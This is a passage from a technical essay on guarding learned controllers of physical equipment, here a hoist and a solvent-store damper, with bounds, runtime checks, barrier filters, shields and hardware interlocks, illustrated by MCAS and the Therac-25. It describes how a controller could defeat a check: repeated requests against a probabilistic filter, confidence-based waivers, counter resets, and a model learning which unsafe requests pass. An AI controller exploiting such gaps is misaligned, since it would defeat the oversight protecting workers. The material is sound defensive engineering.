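| Duration | *d*ₖ ≤ *d*max | The motor stops after the time that 10 points should take | The brake reapplies after the longest normal lift |
| Count | number of actions in any period *W* ≤ *N*max | 3 an hour | 100 a day |
| Total | sum of Δₖ, or of *d*ₖ, in any period *W* ≤ *S*max | 30 points an hour | 4 hours of released time a day |

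A rate bound can limit how fast the equipment moves as well as how often. The damper needs both limits, because a plate that slams shut can damage the duct even if it moves only once a day.

The count matters most for the hoist in a protections-only case. With the same check and interlock, which together let through 1 unsafe request in 100,000, a broken controller that made a request every second would cause about 315 unsafe releases a year, nearly one a day. A limit of 100 requests a day would reduce this to about one every three years and still leave room for busy days, since the normal average is 55. That is still far too many unsafe releases for most hoists, and better devices would have to provide the rest of the reduction. If the check makes random errors, each repeated request also gives it another chance to make one.

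Limiting how long the brake can be released does little on its own. In free fall, a load drops 1.2 metres in half a second. Friction and gearing would slow the fall in a real hoist, but no release is short enough to be safe when nothing is holding the load, so safety has to depend on the condition about the motor.

Bounds on size and rate together limit the total only over short periods. The most that the damper can close in a period *W* is

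Δmax × (⌊*W* ÷ τ⌋ + 1)

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the extra 1 is there because the first request doesn't have to wait. Over 40 minutes this comes to 10 × 9 = 90 points.

### Ten permitted requests

Once the air in the store has settled, the vapour concentration equals the release rate divided by the airflow. Suppose the damper starts fully open and the controller requests closure at every opportunity.

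| Closing request | Minutes after the first | Opening | Airflow (m³/h) | Settled vapour concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 100% | 2,000 | 0.03% |
| 1st | 0 | 90% | 1,800 | 0.033% |
| 5th | 20 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.06% |
| 7th | 30 | 30% | 600 | 0.1% |
| 8th | 35 | 20% | 400 | 0.15% |
| 9th | 40 | 10% | 200 | 0.3% |
| 10th | 45 | Shut | 0 | Never settles |

All of these requests are within the bounds on size and rate. The ninth takes the store above its limit, and the tenth stops the airflow, after which the vapour keeps accumulating. In a store of 100 m³, a concentration of 0.25% then takes 75 minutes to reach 1%. That is enough time for a detector or a person to act, but the bounds were supposed to make this unnecessary.

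The size bound fails because moving the damper ten points doesn't always add the same amount of danger. The first request raises the settled concentration by about 0.003 percentage points, and the ninth raises it by 0.15, or 45 times as much. Engineers like to set limits in the actuator's units because those are easy to measure, but the hazard is measured in different units and depends on where the plate already is.

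Adding a limit on the total change per hour only delays the damper's closing. If the controller may close the damper by at most 30 points in any hour, it makes three requests, waits until the first is an hour old, and makes three more. The ninth request now comes after 130 minutes instead of 40, and the tenth after three hours. The delay could be worthwhile if somebody visits the store every hour, but it changes very little on an unattended night shift.

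The store needs a limit on position. A mechanical stop at 30% opening allows the first seven requests and physically prevents the eighth. Airflow can't fall below 600 m³/h while the fan is running normally, so the concentration settles at no more than 0.1%. The controller can still cut airflow by 70%, which preserves most of the possible heat saving. The stop is itself a protective device that needs inspection.

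A stop at 12% would also meet the site limit, but with no margin. At 30%, the vapour release could rise to two and a half times its normal rate, or the fan could lose 60% of its airflow, before the store reached the limit. Some of that margin is needed because the calculation assumes that the vapour mixes evenly. Solvent vapour is usually heavier than air and collects near the floor, so a pocket there can be concentrated enough to burn even when the average is 0.1%. Someone has to measure concentrations at floor level with the damper against its stop before anyone relies on this calculation.

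### MCAS, a limited action that could repeat

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX had the same flaw, although it was conventional software rather than a learned controller. The aircraft's large engines sat further forward than on earlier 737s, which made the control column feel too light at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

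According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second and by at most 2.5° per activation, so a full activation took about nine seconds. These limits applied to the rate and size of each movement, but there was no effective limit on the total movement. If the pilots corrected the movement with their electric trim switches and the sensor's angle reading was still high, MCAS reset itself and acted again five seconds later. Each activation moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its position.

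KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigator, traces this reset to an assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral. If they always did, 2.5° would also have limited the total, but any part of a movement they left uncorrected accumulated. The stabiliser had 17.1° of travel, but only 4.2° was on the nose-down side of the aircraft's centreline, so two full activations from the centreline were enough to use it all. In a simulator test in December 2018, two activations without correction made the control column "too heavy" to move, according to a Seattle Times account reported in the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*.

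*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes the Lion Air flight 610 crash of 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. Later in the flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots didn't fully counter the last few.

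On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the sensors differed by 59° and the first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds. The captain corrected only part of it, and MCAS acted again. The crew then switched off power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data are consistent with the power being back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

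MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°, but in March 2016, during development, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5° at low speeds. KNKT records that the hazard kept its classification of "major", a middle grade that covers reduced control and extra work for the crew. Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case, and the limit there had barely changed.

Boeing told investigators that its simulator trials let MCAS run to its full authority and beyond before the pilots responded, but according to a passage reproduced by AirInsight, the tests never covered a movement reaching the full 2.5°. The passage adds that repeated activations without enough correction could drive the stabiliser to its maximum deflection, and that the failure's effects should have been reconsidered. Boeing's trials also moved the stabiliser directly, without a false sensor reading, so the pilots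 didn't face the other alarms that such a reading would set off. Boeing assumed in its assessment that pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. The NTSB found that the crews on the accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight before the first crash, didn't respond that way.

Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, added the missing bounds. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and the total movement can't exceed 2.5° even if the pilots interrupt it. MCAS also stops if the stabiliser passes a reference position, chosen so that the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The software blocks MCAS if the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5°.

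A limit of one activation per event depends on what counts as an event. A faulty sensor that swung above and below the threshold could start one event after another. Boeing added signal processing to handle oscillating false readings. The position limit also applies regardless of the number of events.

A 30-point cap on the damper's total closing has the same flaw if the count resets whenever the damper opens. The controller could close the damper by 30 points, open it by one, which restores little of the airflow, and then close it by another 30. The count should reset only when the damper is back at its starting position, and a switch on the damper that the controller can't influence should confirm this.

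## The runtime check: software that admits or refuses each request

A mechanical stop can hold the damper at 30%, but it can't count brake releases or time the gap between two requests, so the runtime check has to enforce limits on those. In its simplest form, the check is a list of comparisons, such as whether the gates are shut and whether the day's count of brake releases is under 100.

A list like this works when the danger is present at the moment of the request. But closing the damper makes the air worse over the following minutes, and by then it may be too late to reopen the damper. The check therefore has to account for what the equipment could still do after the action.

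### Simplex: a trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, here the learned controller, with a simpler and often clumsier fallback. The runtime check is a decision module that chooses which of the two drives the equipment. Engineers certify the fallback and the decision module in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

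For the damper, the fallback could be a few lines of code that open the plate fully. One cycle then runs as follows:

1. Sensors report the vapour concentration and the damper's position.
2. The learned controller requests a movement.
3. The decision module predicts the state of the store at the next cycle if the movement goes ahead.
4. If the fallback could still keep vapour below the site limit from that state, the module admits the request.
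5. If it couldn't, the module refuses the request and the fallback opens the damper.
6. When the air is clean enough, the learned controller gets control back.

The last step needs a rule for when the fallback gives back control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes latched designs, where the fallback keeps control until a set release condition holds, from unlatched ones, where control returns as soon as the system is back in its safe region. The hoist should have a latched check, because an unlatched one could apply and release the brake many times in a minute.

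The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed the aircraft's state and a manoeuvre that would still work, but not the reason the pilot had stopped flying.

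*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

### The fallback must still be able to cope

A car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall still satisfies the rule "don't hit the wall", but it needs roughly 100 metres to stop, so it is certain to crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the states that a rule allows from the smaller set of states that are safe. For a car at distance *d* from the wall with maximum deceleration *a*, the safe speeds *v* are those with *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

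A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. Every sound runtime check admits an action only if the state will still be recoverable afterward. If the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it safe indefinitely, because in each cycle either the check admits an action that leaves the state recoverable or the fallback takes over from a recoverable state.

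The check has to act before the vapour concentration reaches the limit because the fallback takes time. With the solvent store's damper shut and vapour entering at its normal rate, the concentration rises by 0.01 percentage points a minute. Suppose the check runs once a minute and the fallback takes two minutes to open the damper fully. The concentration can rise by 0.01 points before the check runs again and by up to 0.02 more while the damper opens, so the fallback should take over at 0.22% instead of 0.25%. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to calculate the first part of this margin, the rise between checks, from the fastest possible rate of change and the length of one cycle.

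Engineers can compute the boundary of the recoverable states in advance and store it, or the check can simulate the fallback from the predicted state for each request. Storing the boundary leaves less to compute while the equipment runs, but finding it is hard for systems with many variables, and the methods that can do so often exclude safe states. Simulation works better for complicated equipment, but each run must end in a state known to be safe, such as a stationary load with the brake on. Otherwise, the equipment could still become unsafe after the simulated period. Prediction errors also tend to grow with the length of the simulation.

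If the engineers know little about what the fallback can handle, they have to draw the boundary cautiously, and the check will refuse many harmless requests. Some designs reduce these refusals by having several fallbacks, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). On the damper, a mild fallback might hold the plate still and a stronger one might open it.

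### Barrier functions

Simplex hands control over completely. A control barrier function allows a lighter intervention, in which a filter changes the request only as much as safety requires. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the general condition, which in its simplest form is

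d*h*/d*t* + *r* × *h* ≥ 0

where *r* is a positive constant. The system may approach the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the limit it can't move any further towards it.

The solvent store gives an example with one variable, the vapour concentration *C*, written as a fraction. The site limit is 0.0025, so *h* = 0.0025 − *C*. In 100 m³ of evenly mixed air, with 0.6 m³/h of vapour entering and airflow *Q*, the concentration changes at a rate of (0.6 − *QC*) ÷ 100 per hour. Let *r* be 6 per hour, which allows the concentration to use up about a tenth of the remaining gap each minute. The condition then becomes

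*Q* ≥ 600 − 0.9 ÷ *C*

| Vapour concentration | Lowest permitted airflow (m³/h) | Lowest permitted opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% or less | 0 | Shut |
| 0.2% | 150 | 7.5% |
| 0.225% | 200 | 10% |
| 0.25% | 240 | 12% |

If the concentration is 0.225% and the controller requests an opening of 5%, the filter changes the request to 10%. It leaves a request for 20% unchanged. At the site limit, the lowest opening the filter allows is 12%, the same figure as in the hazard analysis.

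This filter saves more heat than a mechanical stop at 30% because it lets the damper close completely while the air is clean. But safety then depends on the vapour sensor and on a motor that moves the damper quickly. The example assumes that airflow changes instantly, and a real filter would need the damper's position as a second variable.

The recoverability requirement still applies, because at every permitted concentration some available action has to satisfy the condition. If the fan loses 90% of its airflow, a fully open damper passes only 200 m³/h. At a concentration of 0.25%, the formula still gives 240 m³/h, which the damper can't deliver at any opening.

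The formula also depends on the accuracy of the facts behind it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) wrote an assurance argument for a neural-network controller behind a filter of this kind, aimed at US military airworthiness rules. They ask for evidence that includes a signed-off safety constraint, reviewed models of the vehicle, limits on outside disturbances, documented delays, the mathematical derivation and an analysis of awkward cases. They note that the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints address. An argument based on a barrier function for vapour, for example, would not cover a fire in the duct.

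### Shields

A shield does the same job for systems that engineers can describe with a finite list of states. The hoist has eight states, because the gates are open or shut, the motor is holding or not, and the brake is on or off. Three are dangerous because the brake is off and either a gate is open or the motor is not holding. The engineers mark these three, then work backwards and mark every state from which someone or something could force the hoist into a marked one. The shield permits only actions that lead to unmarked states.

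Working backwards can reveal problems that a simple list of conditions would miss. If anyone can open a gate while the load is moving, by this reasoning no release is safe, and the shield would refuse them all. The hoist therefore needs a lock that keeps the gates shut while the brake is off.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and never alters a request that was already safe. The paper proves that any controller behind a perfect filter stays safe, even during training, provided that it starts in a recoverable state. It also shows that the filter need not reduce the performance the controller eventually reaches. But these results assume that a perfect filter exists, and real filters have to work with imperfect sensors and models. The paper also cites earlier work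 in which controllers that did not account for their filter kept attempting unsafe actions, and the equipment oscillated as the filter repeatedly overrode them.

Penalising unsafe requests during training is a weaker measure than overriding them at runtime. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared a penalty with a hard override in simulation, using the same safety condition for both. On a quadrotor drone confined to a vertical plane, the controller with only a penalty had a violation rate of up to 35%, while the one with the override had no violations.

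### When the controller can keep asking

A check that compares the state of a gate switch with a fixed rule gives the same answer however often the controller repeats a request. Some checks are less definite, such as those that run random simulations of each request or score it with a second learned model. Engineers measure how often these checks admit an unsafe request.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, draft, September 2026) shows why that measurement can mislead. Suppose a check wrongly admits 5% of unsafe requests, every request is unsafe, and the check's errors are independent. The probability that it admits at least one request in *k* tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 0.40 for ten tries and 0.92 for fifty. Many planners generate a batch of candidate actions and carry out the first one that passes, so a controller can make repeated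 tries without trying to defeat the check.

If the check has a 5% chance of admitting each unsafe request, the chance that it admits at least one of ten depends on how its errors are related. If one fault causes all the errors, the check admits either all ten requests or none, and the chance stays at 5%. In the worst case, no two errors ever occur together, and the chance rises to 50%.

Wan and colleagues address this by certifying the whole set of permitted actions before seeing the request. The check uses its readings to calculate a set meant to contain only safe actions, and admits a request if it is in that set. An action counts as safe only if it also leaves the fallback able to cope. If the probability that the set contains any unsafe action is 5%, the risk of admitting an unsafe request is at most 5%, even if the controller makes fifty attempts at that decision. Wan and colleagues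 prove that this bound is exact for a single decision, meaning that the highest probability with which any controller could get an unsafe request admitted equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action.

For the damper, suppose the sensor reads 0.2% and may be wrong by 0.025 percentage points either way. The true concentration could be as high as 0.225%, so the check permits openings of 10% or more. The check sets this minimum before the controller requests an opening.

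Over a longer period, the bound is

probability of any violation ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range that the check treats as possible. εₜ is the probability that, at decision *t*, the check permits an action that isn't safe for every state in that range, and the sum is over all decisions in the period. η is the risk left over from the design work, such as the risk of an error in the analysis of the fallback.

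Errors in calculating the permitted set can dominate the bound, as some invented figures for the hoist show. Suppose Γ and η are each 1 in 10,000 over a year. If the calculation never errs, the bound is 1 in 5,000. If it errs once in a million decisions, 20,000 requests add 0.02 and the bound rises to about 1 in 50. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend making the calculation deterministic, so that εₜ is zero and the only uncertainty is in the state estimate.

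If a check reads thirteen independent quantities and uses a 95% range for each, the chance that all thirteen ranges contain the true values is only about 51%.

The bound also depends on two main assumptions. First, the controller must have no way around the check. A request outside the permitted set must lead to the fallback, and nothing else may connect the controller to the actuator. A rule that waives the check when the controller reports high confidence would break this assumption, because a faulty controller can report high confidence every time. Second, the design work must be right about the fallback and the limits, apart from the risk counted in η. Wan and colleagues consider only one check on one path to the equipment, so a site with several separately checked paths would need a new analysis.

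### What the readings can't distinguish

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every check, however clever. Take two states that call for different decisions, so that an action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Let *a* be the probability that the check permits an unsafe action in the unsafe state, *b* the probability that it refuses the safe action in the safe state, and δ a measure of how different the readings are in the two states, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Then

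*a* + *b* + δ ≥ 1

The badly stacked load leaning against the hoist's shaft wall is a case of this kind. If no sensor responds to the lean, δ is 0, and a check that refuses only 5% of normal releases must admit at least 95% of releases with a leaning load. If a camera raises δ to 0.6, the check could admit as few as 35% of those releases, which is still poor.

Getting around this problem takes better engineering rather than better software. A cage around the goods could keep them from leaning, which would remove the dangerous state. The check could permit only actions that are safe in both states, and hand over to the fallback when there are none. A better sensor would raise δ.

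### Replacing the model

The bound contains no term for the learned controller. If the check is sound, engineers can therefore retrain or replace the model without losing the guarantee, as long as the check, its sensors and the fallback stay the same and the new model gets no extra route to the actuator. The check will refuse more requests from a worse model, which lowers performance. The site still needs a procedure for installing the new model. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a runtime check should add to some confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

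A statistical check that tests requests one at a time gives no such freedom. Its overall risk depends on how many requests the model makes and what they are. The site could limit the controller to ten requests and require an error rate of 0.5% per request, which would keep the total risk to at most 5% if the requests were chosen in advance. But a new model might learn from refusals which unsafe requests tend to get through. Ruling that out would require studying the new model, which the check was supposed to make unnecessary.

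### How checks fail

Suppose the vapour sensor sticks at 0.1% while the damper is open and that reading is still correct. The learned controller requests that the damper close because the reading indicates clean air, and the barrier filter permits it based on the same reading. With the damper shut, vapour passes the site limit after 15 minutes and becomes flammable after 90, even though both programs have followed their rules. A second sensor of a different type would help if the check reads it directly.

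In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey systems that predict the results of actions before taking them. They warn that when one model both proposes and evaluates actions, both parts can fail together because they share data and internal representations. A check that relies on the controller's own predictions is therefore weak evidence of safety.

An inaccurate model of the plant can cause problems even when the sensors work. The barrier filter for the damper assumes that 0.6 m³/h of vapour enters the store. If the real figure is 1.2 m³/h and the controller always requests as little air as possible, the filter lets the concentration settle at 0.35%. The engineers could design for 1.2 m³/h instead, but this would raise the lowest opening at the site limit to 24% and waste heat on ordinary days. The design would still depend on the inflow never exceeding 1.2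 m³/h.

A check often intervenes too late for the same reason: it assumes that events will be slower, or the equipment faster, than they are. Barak Or gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. It travels 0.3 metres during a 0.25-second reaction delay and 0.45 metres while braking. With a safety margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If the delay doubles, the robot needs 1.25 metres, and a check that still uses 0.95 will let it get too close. In the solvent store, the handover at a vapour concentration of 0.22% was early enough for the normal release of vapour. During a spill of 15 m³/h, the same three minutes could take the concentration to 0.97%, just below the flammable limit.

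A fallback can also lack the control authority to recover the system, and Haroon and colleagues deliberately included such a case in their simulations. Their fallback was a standard feedback controller that corrects deviations from balance. They wanted a mathematical certificate that using it would never take the system further from balance. They obtained one for simplified linear models of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and the quadrotor in a vertical plane, but not for a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, which has 12 state variables.

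The failure occurred because the fallback updated its commands every 0.04 seconds, holding them constant in between, while the quadrotor needed an update about every 0.037 seconds. At the slower rate, the worst pattern of deviation grew by a factor of 1.19 with each update, so it would be nearly six times as large after ten updates, or 0.4 seconds. The override was still switched on, but nobody could show that using it would help. A shorter interval or a redesigned fallback might have restored the certificate.

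The learned controller nevertheless flew the simulated quadrotor without triggering an override, including in tests with its mass changed by 30% and with added disturbances. Haroon and colleagues call this a property of the controller under the tested conditions, not a guarantee. The tests are good evidence about the controller, but they never exercised the fallback. Similarly, a year of hoist records without a refused release would not show whether the brake can stop a falling load.

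Finally, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and the fallback run in every cycle. An operating system crash can stop them both. *S3A* (2012) describes moving them to a separate processor, which also protects them from malicious software on the learned controller's computer. The check still depends on software even then, so the interlock has to be independent of both processors.

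### Certified control: the controller has to show its reasons

Simplex depends on the check having accurate information about the equipment's surroundings, which Bloomfield and Rushby considered hard to achieve for a self-driving car. Interpreting the car's cameras and laser scans often requires a neural network that nobody can verify. Jackson and colleagues want a check to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary and to prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional check can't do all of this for a car. For example, a laser scanner picks up reflections from snowflakes. A check that stops the car for a few close reflections will stop it for snow, but one that requires many reflections before stopping may miss a motorcycle. Adding software to distinguish snow from obstacles makes the check more complicated and therefore harder to verify.

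In certified control, the untrusted controller does the difficult interpretation and must supply evidence that the check can verify. Each request comes with a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of sensor readings. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but can't invent any. For a request to keep driving, the controller leaves out laser points reflected by snowflakes and submits points from beyond the car's stopping distance. The check confirms that these points are far enough away, cover the lane ahead and are close enough together. Any obstacle wider and taller than the gaps between the points would have blocked some of them.

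Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The check accepted certificates when the road beyond the confetti was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded reflections from thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. This left a gap in the evidence, so the check refused the request. The check had 32 lines of code, few enough to prove correct by hand, while the controller had 2,162. This comparison somewhat overstates the check's advantage, because 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two software libraries, but a conventional check that filtered out snow itself might need those libraries too.

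The method seems compatible with Wan and colleagues' requirement that the controller must not be able to manipulate the check, because the conclusion holds whichever genuine readings the controller selects. However, a bug in the controller can produce a bad certificate and stop a car that was safe, and a network that maps camera images directly to steering may be unable to supply a certificate. The laser check can also miss a tall, thin pole, and it treats a paper bag like a rock of the same size.

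The hoist's ordinary conditions are too simple to need certificates, but the leaning load might justify them. The controller could submit laser points, signed by the scanner, that show a clear gap between the goods and the shaft wall, and a short program could check the gap. The check would still depend on the scanner. If the scanner had slipped on its mounting, it would sign readings of the wrong part of the shaft, and the check would accept them.

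## Hardware interlocks: protection that does not depend on the model

The hardware interlock has to keep the hoist safe even if the runtime check's computer crashes or its sensors slip out of place. The interlock therefore has its own sensors and acts directly on the power that releases the brake.

### The brake's interlock, contact by contact

A spring holds the hoist's brake on. To release it, current must flow through a coil, an electromagnet that pulls the brake off against the spring. On its way to the coil, the current passes through three electrical contacts in a row:

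power supply → gate contact → motor contact → request contact → brake coil

The gate contact closes only when the shaft gates are shut, and opening a gate mechanically forces it apart. The motor contact is part of a relay, an electrically operated switch, and closes only when a separate sensor shows that the motor is holding the load. The request contact closes when the runtime check admits a request. Opening any of the three contacts cuts the power. The learned controller can affect only the request contact, and closing that contact while a gate is open does not release the brake.

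The gate and motor contacts are permissives, which represent conditions that must hold before an action can start. They also stop an action already under way if one of those conditions no longer holds. If a gate opens during a lift, the coil loses power and the spring applies the brake.

| Fault | Effect on the brake | When people find out |
|---|---|---|
| A wire breaks, or the site loses power | The spring applies it | At once, because the hoist stops |
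| The request contact sticks shut | It stays off after the request ends, but still applies if a gate opens or the motor lets go | Probably at the end of that lift |
| The gate contact sticks shut | None, until a request arrives with a gate open | At the next test, or after an accident |

The stuck gate contact is an undetected dangerous failure. It removes the protection without affecting normal work, so the hoist can run this way for months. Designing the circuit so that a loss of power applies the brake protects against broken wires but not against a contact that fails to open.

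A valve can do the same job as a contact. Suppose compressed air closes the solvent store's damper against a spring. A valve in the air line lets air through only while it has power. When it loses power, it vents the air and the spring opens the damper. A vapour detector with its own sensor can open the damper by cutting the valve's power.

### Stops, relays and safety controllers

The mechanical stop that holds the damper at 30% is the simplest of these devices. It needs no sensor or power, but it blocks the same movements whatever the conditions. Hard-wired permissives, such as the hoist's contacts, respond to conditions and work well when there are only a few conditions, each either true or false. If the interlock also has to time a release or compare two sensors, the relay circuits become large and hard to check.

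A safety-rated programmable controller can handle these extra tasks. It is a small industrial computer that tests itself continually and goes to the safe state if it finds a fault. Engineers must still verify its program and protect it from changes. Its advantage over the learned controller is that the program can be short and have a written specification.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls. The hoist takes the conventional approach. The IET says that current practice under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety functions, does not allow AI components to directly implement safety-related applications.

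Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, agree that industry has typically preferred hardware for critical functions because it is easier to assure. They think this preference can't last for robots that must learn and adapt, and warn that excessive constraints might make a system less safe. This objection is serious for a robot moving among people, where no switch can detect every danger, but weaker for the hoist, which in normal service never needs to release its brake with a gate open.

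### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard the beam, and that its computer was a convenience added to a machine that could work without it. When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25, it relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware protection.

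AECL's March 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for selecting the wrong mode, without justifying either number.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch that sensed the position of the turntable. The turntable put different equipment in the beam's path for each kind of treatment. AECL modified the machines and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant to the Ontario Cancer Foundation recommended a separate position sensor, independent of the computer. In November, a Canadian regulator asked for an independent interlock, but AECL did not install one then.

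In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she didn't know the patient was already in pain.

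The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died five months later. After engineers found no electrical fault, the hospital returned the machine to service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to reproduce the fault and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription.

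The Therac-20 had the same software error. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, new students kept blowing its fuses and tripping its breakers, sometimes three times in a week. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced this to unusual editing sequences and the same bug. The older machine's protective circuits had prevented the beam from turning on, so no patient was in danger. Such a direct comparison of the same error with and without an interlock is rare.

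The fuses had been blowing since the school acquired the machine, and they were evidence of a dangerous defect long before anyone recognised it. A site should therefore investigate every interlock trip, including harmless ones. On the hoist, a trip would mean that the controller had made an unsafe request and the runtime check had allowed it.

The Therac-25's concentrated beam saturated its dose sensors, so they gave a low reading during the overdose. An interlock's sensors therefore have to work in the dangerous condition as well as the normal one.

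In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL added one, along with a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner argue that correcting the known bugs would not have been enough, because "There is always another software bug." They advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control.

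Returning to the subject 24 years later, Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that engineers still often replace hardware protection with software, or put the remaining hardware under software control. She also objects to probabilistic risk assessments. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used one to persuade decision-makers that the accident couldn't happen.

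That evidence comes only from accidents, so it can't show how often the assessments are right. But her explanation is convincing: the calculations leave out design errors because those are hard to quantify. The failure formulas for an interlock have the same limit. Given good records for similar contacts, they can estimate how often contacts stick, but not the chance that an electrician wired the gate contact incorrectly when installing it.

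### Integrity levels and the two measures of failure

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and measures their reliability according to how often they have to act. For functions needed at most once a year (low demand), it uses the average probability that the function fails when needed (PFDavg). For functions that are needed more often (high demand) or are always controlling something (continuous mode), it uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

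| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure | Reduction in risk at low demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

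These numbers cover random hardware failures. A SIL also requires suitable design and verification methods, so a low failure rate alone is not enough to achieve one.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain why there are two measures. If demands are rare, a failed device is harmless until the next demand, so engineers want to know the chance that it will be in a failed state when a demand arrives. If demands are frequent, one will arrive soon after any failure, so engineers want to know how often the device fails.

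Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures and *T* the time between proof tests, which are tests designed to reveal such failures. A failure can occur at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. If λ*T* is small, the probability that the device is in a failed state at a random moment is about

PFDavg = λ*T* ÷ 2

Suppose the brake's interlock has 2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures an hour and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours). Its PFDavg is 0.0088, which is within the SIL 2 range. Equivalently, the hoist has no working interlock for an average of 77 hours a year, and nobody knows which hours those are.

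The failure rate has to cover the whole interlock, so a supplier's certificate for the relay is not enough. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, add the failure probabilities of the sensors, the logic and the final element, which on the hoist is the brake. For the same failure rate and test interval as the hoist's, they calculate that about 56 years would pass before the first failure. A site with one hoist can't confirm such a rate from its own tests and has to rely on records from many similar devices.

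### How often the brake releases when it shouldn't

IET warns that an AI system may increase the number of demands on a safety system. The calculation here includes no risk reduction from the runtime check, so it counts every unsafe request as a demand on the hoist's interlock.

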